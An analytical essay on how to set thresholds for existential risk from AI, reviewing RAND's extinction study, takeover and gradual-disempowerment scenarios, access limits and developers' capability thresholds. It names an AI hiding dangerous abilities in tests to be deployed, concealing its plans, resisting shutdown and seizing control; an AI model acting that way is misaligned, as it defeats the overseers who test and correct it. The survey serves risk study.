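A threshold is most useful if people can tell that a system is about to cross it. Prepotence is hard to judge in advance because its definition depends on what would happen if someone deployed the system, and deploying it to find out would risk the outcome the threshold is meant to prevent.

Critch and Krueger call one kind of failure *unrecognised prepotence*. Developers who don't check, or who check badly, may release a system that is already prepotent. They may also release one that isn't prepotent and fail to notice when it becomes so. Testing can make the first mistake more likely. If developers reject every version that shows dangerous abilities, they may select one that has those abilities but doesn't show them in tests. A system that can plan might also learn to hide them because that helps it get deployed. Critch and Krueger therefore call for a rigorous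 scientific theory of when a system is or might become prepotent.

In an online discussion of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a reader asked whether anyone could predict that publicly available algorithms would combine into something prepotent without knowing how to build it. People probably couldn't predict this in detail, but they can often recognise the ingredients of a danger without being able to produce it, and developers can test for some of those ingredients, such as the ability to replicate.

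Whether a system can be stopped depends on the people trying to stop it as well as on the system, so testing the model is not enough. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, participants played senior American officials advising the president. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. In the example of the self-copying program, spending a single day on that question would have made the difference between stopping the program and failing to stop it.

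*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools to fight it. Whether any would work depends on facts about power grids, networks and governments that no test of an AI model could reveal.

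Better defences could also raise the threshold. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that if people could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would be safe from misaligned systems and from people who used obedient ones to seize power. A superintelligence wouldn't be prepotent in such a world, while a much weaker system might be prepotent in a world with poor defences. If a developer shows that people can stop a model, that result therefore covers only the number of copies in use and the defences in place at the time, and both can change after release.

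## The view that a system must be physically able to finish an extinction

A system that people cannot stop might still be unable to kill all of them. Some researchers therefore base the threshold on whether the system could physically reach the last survivor. In May 2025, RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which tries to answer this question in detail.

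In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explained that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A catastrophe that left survivors did not count, however terrible.

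One convincing scenario would refute this hypothesis, but no number of failed scenarios could prove it, since the next one might work. The team preferred testing scenarios to forecasting, in which people put a number on the risk, often between 0 and 10% by 2100. Such forecasts are still common. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Nobody can check such a figure directly in the way that anyone can check whether the world has enough warheads to kill everyone.

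### Warheads, disease and heat

The RAND team examined three dangers that people commonly regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and a deliberate overheating of the planet.

Nine countries have a little over 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. The team concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every warhead. Humanity is too dispersed for the explosions to hit everyone, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. The team found no plausible way for AI to get around these constraints.

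This is the most reassuring of the three findings, but it depends on the size of today's arsenals. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and it is physically possible to build that many again.

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000 of eight billion people alive, a disease would have to spare just one person in two million. But survivors would also need to find each other. If the 800,000 were spread evenly through the population, a city of a million would have 100 of them. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a population that can reproduce has better prospects than isolated individuals.

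The team judged that a disease could probably be nearly 100% lethal, so the main obstacle is infecting everyone. If 1% of people isolated themselves in time and never caught the disease, 80 million would survive. An AI would have to find and kill them while the people who ran its power stations and data centres were dying. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

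Heat was the most serious case. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction even if AI accelerated it, because people could move to still-habitable places, as far as the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, would leave nowhere on Earth for people to live.

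The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report as calling this scenario a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The RAND team may therefore have found a scenario it doubted anyone could describe, although the report adds that it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it.

Vermeer writes in *Scientific American* that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to kill everyone. This is a weaker claim than the hypothesis he started with. *Extinction of the human species* similarly concludes that extinction from any cause may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

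The three findings are also less reassuring together than separately. The RAND report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine methods. If one catastrophe killed all but one person in 10,000, about 800,000 people would survive. If a second, unrelated catastrophe killed the same proportion of them, 80 would be left. In practice, more would probably survive the second, because the survivors of the first would often be the most isolated and best prepared people. Still, a method that cannot kill everyone by itself could contribute to an extinction. The report also warns that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction could come long after the attack.

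### Four requirements

From the three scenarios the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- **An aim:** its objective is to cause human extinction.
- **Physical control:** it controls the key machinery behind the threat, such as the means of launching weapons or manufacturing chemicals.
- **Persuasion and concealment:** it can get people to help it, and can hide what it is doing for long enough to succeed.
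- **Independence:** it can keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the AI lacked any of these. The team believes that each scenario is too difficult to happen by accident, so something would have to pursue extinction through a long series of steps. Without physical control, the AI could only make plans. If it could not hide them, people would intervene while billions of them were still alive. And if it could not run without people, it would break down along with society before it had killed the survivors.

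The requirement that a system aim to kill people is disputed, because it might kill them as a side effect of pursuing something else. The requirement that it act independently also fails in some cases, though it seems easier to defend.

An AI might aim at extinction, control the necessary machinery and deceive people very well, but run in ordinary data centres that need human staff. If it caused a pandemic that killed 99% of the world's population, the people who ran the power stations would be dead or in hiding, the data centres would shut down, and the 80 million survivors would no longer have an AI pursuing them. A few loyal technicians might keep the system going for a while, but they would themselves be survivors. In this case, the RAND team is right that three of the four capabilities are not enough to cause extinction.

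Suppose the same AI overheats the planet instead. If the greenhouse gases were already in the air when the data centres failed, the Earth would keep heating for centuries without the AI. According to The Sociable, the RAND report's minimum capabilities for this scenario are large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction. They don't include independence from human maintainers, even though the report's general list includes it as a requirement for every scenario.

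One could reply that the heating would take time, which survivors might use to build shelters or clean the air unless the AI was still there to stop them. This reply supports the requirement only if people could do those things with whatever industry they had left on a planet that was becoming uninhabitable. Sienicki and Sienicki seem closer to the truth in saying that a single consequential action can matter even if the system doesn't operate for long. An AI needs to outlast its maintainers if it has to go back for people its method missed, but it may not need to if its method makes the whole Earth unlivable.

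Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four properties, perhaps unintentionally. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous, and they have seen it scheme and deceive. He still opposes shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and that the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He recommends safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. The last three measures make the physical means of extinction harder to obtain and don't change the AI, so they would also help against human attackers.

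### AI that still needs people

Richards and colleagues, writing in the magazine Noema, rely even more heavily on independence. They argue that a superintelligence that still needed people for its power and chips would presumably notice this and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They expect cooperation to be far more likely than competition. They also expect the dependence to last, because data centres "do not build themselves" and robotics advances more slowly than software, which can be copied almost instantly.

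*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI risk, describes a sceptic who predicts that superintelligence will arrive before AI that can maintain itself. The sceptic argues that if a superintelligence brought down civilisation during that interval, it would die out and some humans would survive.

This is a good argument against sudden extinction while AI still depends on people. But an AI that understood its dependence would have a reason to end it, just as a factory owner with a single supplier looks for another. Dependence also protects only the people the AI needs, such as those who keep the electrical grid running, and the AI could keep them working without giving them a say in anything. The oxygen comparison offers little reassurance here, since people preserve plants without consulting them.

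Richards and colleagues don't claim that extinction by AI is impossible, but they count every major step towards a fully automated economy as a "checkpoint" where people could intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument and identify five checkpoints. People can decide:

1. whether to build a superintelligence at all;
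2. whether to give up control of the resources it needs;
3. whether to automate the economy completely;
4. whether to let it have weapons of mass destruction;
5. whether to switch it off when it becomes dangerous.

Other sceptics have focused on whether people would build a dangerous system or leave it running. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2019 that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice what was happening and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.

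Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have a real choice before a superintelligence exists. Their example is a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, where one of them works, which called for a six-month pause in AI development. They are unconvinced by the other four checkpoints, which they think rest on an underestimate of what a superintelligence could do. They say it could, for instance, make money on financial markets or shape public opinion with persuasive messages, and so obtain resources that nobody had decided to give it.

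Richards and colleagues anticipate the point about persuasion and suggest teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI and developing software to combat it, as companies already do against fraudulent emails. These measures would help against familiar kinds of manipulation, but it is harder to say how much they would help against a system more persuasive than any living person.

Yet the reply from Swoboda and colleagues doesn't show that an AI could become independent of people. A system that made a fortune on the stock market would still have to buy its electricity from power stations that people run. It could use money and persuasion to direct human workers, but it would need those workers. The objection is therefore stronger against the checkpoints on weapons and shutdown than against the one on a fully automated economy.

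The main weakness of that checkpoint is that people may not stop there. Automating a mine or a port saves money, and automating an army may win a war, so a country that stopped would fear falling behind one that didn't. Suppose there are ten major steps, and at each one there is a 20% chance that people decide to go no further. If the decisions are independent, the chance that they stop at some point is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. But if the same competitive pressure governs all ten decisions, people who continue past the first step will probably continue past the rest, so the chance of stopping falls towards 20% and the extra checkpoints add little protection.

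Part of the Noema essay is about whether extinction deserves priority, which is a separate question from what an AI would need in order to cause it. The essay compares worrying about rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely it is. Attention and money are limited, it argues, so making extinction a global priority would take both away from dealing with surveillance, disinformation and other harms that AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that this has happened. In California, for example, the governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk.

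### A method nobody has thought of

The RAND team considered only three methods, and critics object that a much more capable AI would have no reason to limit itself to them. A general in 1900 who listed every way he knew to destroy a city would not have included splitting the atom. Researchers could be sure their list was complete only if they knew everything that a mind far better than theirs could invent.

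One answer is that some limits apply to every mind. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence would have to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. In chess, for example, no player, however brilliant, can checkmate a lone king with only a king and a bishop. If killing everyone were impossible in the same way, extra intelligence would make no difference.

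But few of the limits in the RAND study are of this kind. The number of warheads depends on current arsenals, and an AI that could build factories could change it. The study's heating scenario allows for new manufacturing, which largely removes the physical obstacle. The remaining obstacle is doing something so large without anyone noticing, and a more capable AI would be better at overcoming it.

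A second defence of the study is that its critics offer nothing to test. If someone says that a superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone but doesn't describe one, it's hard to imagine what evidence could count against the claim. The RAND team at least named its methods, so others can check its figures and dispute its assumptions. Chin notes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to put less effort into concrete scenarios and models of the risk than into making sure that nobody builds a misaligned superintelligence.

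The critics can reply that people often predict an outcome without knowing how it will happen. Anyone who plays against the chess program Stockfish can be sure of losing without knowing which moves it will make. But that confidence comes from a long record of games, and there is no record of superintelligences fighting humanity. Researchers also have good reason not to publish detailed routes to extinction, so the absence of a published route is weak evidence that none exists.

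The objection succeeds against anyone who treats the RAND study as proof of safety, because the study's three scenarios can't rule out an unknown method. But the possibility of an unknown method doesn't justify a high estimate of the risk either. Anyone who says that extinction is likely needs further reasons, such as MIRI's argument that a superintelligence would win any conflict with people, and the estimate can be no more certain than those reasons.

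### Taking control first

The RAND team deliberately counted only complete extinction, so its test is too strict as a threshold for existential risk in general. The study doesn't rule out permanent disempowerment or irreversible collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki defend treating extinction separately, because showing that AI could cause a global disaster does not show that it could kill everyone. By the same reasoning, people could still lose control to an AI that would struggle to kill everyone.

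Critics add that taking control could make extinction much easier. The RAND scenarios begin with an AI that faces billions of free people and has to kill them before they can organise a response. Conquerors have rarely taken control that way. In May 1940, after four days of fighting, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, or 0.01% of the Dutch population of about nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered almost at once.

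An AI that had taken control of the world in this way would no longer need most of what the RAND team lists. It would have no one left to hide from. It could have people maintain its machines for decades while it built robots to take over their work, and if it then wanted to kill everyone, it could take as long as it liked. Persuasion and independence would still matter, but it would not need both from the start. A study of whether an AI could kill everyone in a single campaign cannot rule out this slower route.

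The Dutch example doesn't explain how an AI would acquire the equivalent of the army and air force that made Germany's threats believable. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting, and an AI would face the same problem unless it controlled the whole world.

Present systems appear closer to causing a loss of control than to finishing an extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's judgement that today's systems cannot cause a loss of control. For that to change, according to Axios, AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list overlaps with RAND's requirements for physical control and concealment, but does not include an aim of extinction or the ability to run without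 people.

The gap between the two thresholds could soon matter. Franzen reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. An AI that did so would still depend on human engineers for electricity, and that dependence alone would make it fail the RAND test in any scenario that required it to hunt down survivors. Governments would nonetheless face an emergency. RAND's researchers evidently take that possibility seriously, since Vermeer also helped run the RAND exercise on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

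## The view that danger depends on access and society, not on one system

Superintelligence, strategic awareness, prepotence and the RAND requirements are all criteria for classifying individual systems. Other researchers think the danger depends more on what people connect AI to and on how well society copes with the results. If they are right, a thousand systems that none of those criteria would classify as dangerous could together cause an existential catastrophe.

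### Small harms that add up

The usual picture of existential risk from AI is what Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* risk, in which one superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. Ord even defines "catastrophe" as a single decisive event rather than several bad events that add up. In Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* alternative, many AI systems, each affecting only part of society at first, cause disruptions that make one another worse and weaken society before a final shock.

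Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals break into networks through people's refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out, and years of disinformation make it harder for people to cooperate on restoring order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

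Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a similar argument in three steps. AI causes several different harms, the harms interact so that the total is much worse than the sum, and the total is large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. The second step is the important one. Bales gives four ways in which some harms could weaken society's ability to deal with all the others:

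- Unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state.
- One emergency uses up the people and money needed for the next, as Covid-19 left Britain's health services with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Rich people can protect themselves from many of the harms, so they have less reason to act.
- Disinformation makes it hard to agree on what is wrong.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how AI-driven disruptions can exhaust a society's resilience without growing larger, if they also weaken its ability to recover. Society starts with 100 points of resilience, disruptions remove 6 points a year, and society repairs 10% of the accumulated damage each year. The damage levels off at 60 points, where annual repairs equal new harm. But if the disruptions also cut the repair rate to 5%, the damage heads towards 120 points, and society runs out of resilience after about 35 years.

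Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that writers on gradual risk consider only the feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. In the toy model, public alarm that raised the repair rate to 20% would limit the damage to 30 points.

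This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario includes protests and whose diagram of rising risk shows temporary recoveries. But the protests in her scenario only add to the disorder, and she doesn't explain why resistance would never succeed. Jedlička doesn't conclude that society is safe, either. The expectation of transformative AI might cause an upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", before any system crosses a technical threshold, just as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail.

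Showing that a collapse would be permanent is harder than showing that it would do damage. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 turned from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. Interconnection helps explain how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, so the accumulative argument is much more convincing about catastrophe than about existential catastrophe.

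### Losing control without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process that needs no collapse, and they have a better explanation of why it might be permanent. People influence governments and economies by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because these institutions can't function without them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence, and one way it could do so starts with jobs and ends with the state:

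1. AI does a growing range of work as well as people and more cheaply. Firms that keep human workers lose business to firms that don't.
2. Wages make up a smaller share of national income, and more of it goes to the owners of AI.
3. The government collects less tax from workers and more from automated firms.
4. The government now depends less on its citizens, so it has less reason to educate them, consult them or keep them content.
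5. Policy increasingly favours the automated firms that pay for everything, which speeds up the first step.
6. Citizens who want to reverse the process have lost the bargaining power they would need to do it.

Suppose wages supply 60% of a government's tax revenue and human-run businesses supply the rest. A general strike would cut off nearly all of it within weeks, so the government would have to negotiate. If wages supplied 5% and automated firms 95%, the factories would keep running during the same strike and the government would lose only 5% of its revenue.

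This outcome could occur even if every AI system in the chain pursued the goal its users intended, such as cutting a firm's costs or helping a ministry raise revenue. Bales adds that AI may perform best when it pursues something easy to measure, such as gross domestic product, which can rise while people's lives get worse. A group that stopped delegating to AI could lose out to groups that continued.

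The link between tax revenue and political power is weaker than the chain implies. Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, though it was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians as nurses, soldiers and civil servants. No government has ever been able to replace all of these workers, so history provides little evidence either way. The sixth step, which would make the loss existential, is the least certain, because voters might tax or restrict automated firms while they still could.

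Chin likewise describes gradual loss of control as caused by many agents, with no single defining event. Much of the remedy would therefore have to come after deployment, through managing how AI enters the economy and making sure people without jobs can still afford to live.

### Limiting access when nobody knows the threshold

If the danger depends so much on what AI can reach, one response is to limit what it can reach. Stix and colleagues recommend this in their *Loss of Control Playbook*, which divides loss of control into three degrees according to how severe the harm is and how hard it would be to interrupt:

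- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. The economic damage stays below the level at which American officials treat an event as a national one.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

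Only the strict degree is existential, and researchers can't yet say which abilities would take a system that far. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things that an organisation using AI can already control: the deployment context (what the system is for and where it operates), the system's affordances and its permissions.

For example, under this approach, a water company that wants AI to forecast demand gives the system readings from the pipes but no connection to the pumps, because forecasting doesn't require controlling them. If the company later wants the system to adjust the pumps, engineers first list everything the connection would make possible, including the worst uses. They then permit only small changes and require a person to approve larger ones. They also check whether a failure could spread to the hospitals and power stations that use the water.

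These limits don't depend on correctly measuring the system's abilities or goals. A system that can't reach the pumps can't misuse them directly, whether it is highly capable, hostile or faulty. Stix and colleagues expect occasional faults even if researchers solve alignment.

The drawback is that the limits have to last. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to give AI broader access in higher-stakes settings. If society enters the state of vulnerability they describe, they think the best it can do is hold that state in "perennial suspension" through testing, monitoring and emergency plans. Limits on access also do little against gradual disempowerment, where each new permission may be sensible and the harm comes from all of them together.

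### Five dimensions without a formula

Sienicki and Sienicki assess capability as one of five dimensions. The last column of this table shows which dimensions an organisation can change while using the same model.

| Dimension | What an assessor would ask | Can the user change it without changing the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well does the system do the tasks that matter in this setting? | Only partly, for example by adding tools |
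| Autonomy | How far does it choose and carry out actions without approval at each step? | Yes |
| Access | Through which tools, organisations and people can it affect the world? | Yes |
| Persistence | How long can its activity continue, for example through memory or scheduled tasks? | Yes |
| Strategic competence | How well does it anticipate other people's responses and adapt its plans? | Only partly |

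Autonomy, access and persistence, three of the five factors, depend largely on how people set the system up and may differ for every customer. A developer who tests a model before release can therefore learn only part of what the assessment requires.

Sienicki and Sienicki write a system's potential to affect the world on its own as *g*(*C*, *A*, *X*, *P*, *S*), where each letter stands for a dimension (*X* is access), but they don't specify *g*. They give the dimensions no weights and warn against using them as a checklist. They also don't assume that a higher score on a dimension makes a system more dangerous, since a new ability might help it catch errors.

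Their caution fits the evidence, but it leaves assessors without a rule for combining the five answers. Two assessors could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the system was an existential threat. The dimensions are useful for finding gaps in an argument. For instance, someone who calls a model an existential threat because of its test scores has addressed capability and perhaps strategic competence, but still has to explain how the model would get access.

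### Slow institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, are more optimistic about society's role. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. Two of them argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and that people should not treat it as a separate species.

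Kapoor and colleagues note, for example, that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. If the same holds in banks, armies and ministries, a model that crosses a capability threshold doesn't transform the world immediately, and people have time to see what it does in limited use and to prepare. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely on aligning models or on keeping them from people who would misuse them.

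They also doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development enough to remove these obstacles. AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, but when they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

Slow adoption protects against harm from authorised uses of AI. For example, a hospital has to wait for regulators before it lets AI prescribe drugs. But this delay doesn't stop an AI system from breaking into the hospital's network, or a criminal from using one to do so. Slow institutions also don't rule out gradual disempowerment, which could take decades. They give people longer to notice it, but firms still save money by handing more work to AI.

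Reformers may also remove some of the protection on purpose. Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every obstacle, and they ask how drug testing could become faster so that patients benefit sooner. This aim is reasonable, but removing a delay also leaves less time to catch mistakes. Their position therefore depends on resilience growing at least as fast as the delays shrink.

### Is dynamite dangerous without a match?

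In *Where are the red lines for AI?*, von Wendt argues that a system with no access to anything should still count as dangerous if it would be dangerous once connected, just as people consider dynamite dangerous even when nobody is holding a burning match next to it. He regards access restrictions as an inherently insecure way to contain a dangerous system, because someone could lift them by accident or on purpose.

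One reader of the essay objected that dynamite is explosive from the moment it is made and then stays mostly inert, while a system that learns begins as a design that can do little harm. The system acquires its most dangerous abilities through long contact with the outside world, because acting effectively in many real situations takes practice with many kinds of input and output. The reader concluded that engineers should not keep connecting such systems to more internet channels, sensors and machinery while still changing their code.

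Von Wendt answered that he had used the dynamite comparison only to argue that a system that is dangerous with access is also dangerous without it. He said he had never meant it as a model of how AI works.

The two claims are compatible. Von Wendt's is about a system as it is today, and the reader's is about how it became that way and what it may become. If a model stops learning when its developer releases it, one assessment can hold for as long as the model and its tools stay the same. But the assessment goes out of date if the model keeps learning from the world, so time spent connected is a reason to test it again.

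Another problem with von Wendt's rule is that almost anything is dangerous with enough access. A program that picks random numbers could start a nuclear war if someone gave it control of nuclear missiles, but nobody would call it an existential threat while it draws lottery numbers. The rule needs to specify how much access to assume. A sensible standard would be the access that an ordinary customer could easily grant or that the system could obtain for itself. A capable general-purpose agent would count as dangerous by that standard, but the lottery program would not.

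Limits on access can be useful even when a system is itself dangerous. Quarries, for example, store dynamite and detonators separately. But this separation is harder to maintain for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that read-only access to a database prevents a system from altering the records directly, but it may still lead to harm if people act on the system's output or pass that output to systems with broader permissions.

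### What a threshold for single systems would miss

If 1,000 hospitals all use different scheduling software, and each program fails on one day in a thousand, then on an average day one hospital is in trouble and its neighbours can take its patients. Suppose all 1,000 then switch to the same AI model, which also fails on one day in a thousand, but for a reason that affects every copy. About once every three years, the software fails at every hospital on the same day. Testing the model alone would not reveal this difference, because it fails no more often than the software it replaced.

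A threshold for single systems would also fail to flag any system in the chain from wages to political power, because each one does only its job. A threshold fixed today could become too lenient if society weakens, just as whether a system is prepotent depends on people's defences. Bales argues that a society in crisis would be easier to take over, since it would be worse at recognising the danger and agreeing on a response. If a few people or institutions held most of the power, one strike against them might be enough to take over. Some historians give this as the reason the Spanish found it easier to conquer large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, than North America, where it was spread out.

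Capability thresholds would still be useful even if the accumulative view is right. Kasirzadeh's scenario for catastrophe begins with an AI-driven cyberattack on three continents, and small laboratories have also used AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Tests for hacking and biological abilities, which are already part of developers' own thresholds, could identify the systems involved before anyone used them to cause harm. Preventing the attack would help even if it would have been fatal only because of earlier damage. It would not be a complete defence, because a severe solar storm could hit the same weakened power grids.

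Gradual disempowerment depends on capability too, since firms replace people only when AI does the work well enough. A government could set a warning threshold at AI that can do most paid work. But withholding one model would achieve little if competing models could do the same jobs, so the response would have to include measures such as new taxes or rules that reserve certain decisions for people.

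Kasirzadeh recommends combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Those bodies would need to know when accumulated damage was approaching a critical level. She does not specify what the critical levels are or which early signs would reveal them, so anyone who bases the threshold on damage to society rather than on an AI system's capabilities still has to work out where to set it.

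## The capability thresholds AI developers use

A company that has just trained a model has to decide whether to sell it and how closely to guard it, without waiting for someone to work out how much damage society can absorb. Most leading developers make these decisions by setting thresholds on what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers 12 companies with published safety policies. METR describes a capability threshold as a level of ability that would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards. Eight of the policies include conditions for halting development.

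### From a threat to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a developer starts with a *threat model*, an account of how an AI model could lead to a particular harm. Suppose the developer worries that a biology graduate with little laboratory experience might try to start an epidemic. The developer asks what stops such people today. If the main obstacle is practical know-how, the dangerous ability is giving advice good enough to replace an experienced colleague.

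To test whether a model has crossed the threshold, the developer might ask graduates to plan harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. If 10% of the search-engine group produce a workable plan and 50% of the other group do, the model has probably crossed the threshold. The developer then adds safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous conversations and tighter security for the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights need protection because anyone who stole them could run the model without the filters.

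The approach took shape in 2023, when Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and, separately, for the tendency to use them harmfully. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or its own goals were wrong. That assumption allows a developer to classify a model by its capabilities alone.

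Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea of such policies, called the dangerous abilities *tripwires* in a 2024 paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. He argued that a good tripwire belongs to a plausible threat model in which the damage would be very great without safeguards. The safeguards should be demanding, since easy ones don't need a formal commitment. The ability should be described clearly enough to guide the design of tests, and it should be one that might appear fairly soon. The last two criteria favour dangers that developers can measure in the next few years, which aren't necessarily the dangers that could end humanity.

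Developers also need warning before a model reaches a critical threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore includes "alert thresholds", set a little below the critical ones, to flag a model line that might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose the critical level is 100 points on some scale, models gain 5 points a month, and full assessments are six months apart. The alert threshold then has to be 70 points or lower. If progress speeds up to 10 points a month, it has to be 40 or lower. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once required a fixed safety margin of this kind. It dropped the requirement in October 2024, according to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be.

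### The thresholds compared

Anthropic's policy reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's has two types of level, "tracked" for significant harm and "critical" for severe harm.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
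|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | *Known weapons:* gives significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons that could be catastrophic. *New weapons:* lets a well-funded team do without the few world-class specialists it would otherwise need | *High:* gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. *Critical:* helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without people | *Tracked:* helps groups with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. *Critical:* the same kind of help adds expected harm on a severe scale |
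| Cyberattack | No threshold | *High:* automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | *Critical:* helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
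| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation | *High:* is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. *Critical:* is a superhuman AI researcher, or delivers a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | *Critical (acceleration):* has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. *Critical (automation):* can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
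| Loss of control | People rely on it heavily and give it extensive access, and it is autonomous and deceptive enough that it could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe | No threshold | *Tracked:* knows enough about its situation, and is stealthy enough, that Google can't rule out its "significantly undermining human control" |

The weapons thresholds all compare a model's help with a fixed baseline in the past. OpenAI compares novices using the model with novices using the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic suggests a baseline of a world with only the best models of 2023. If the baseline moved with each new model, the danger could grow without any model crossing the threshold. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points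 over the model before it, ten models would raise it by 20 points. But a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would see an increase of only two points each time.

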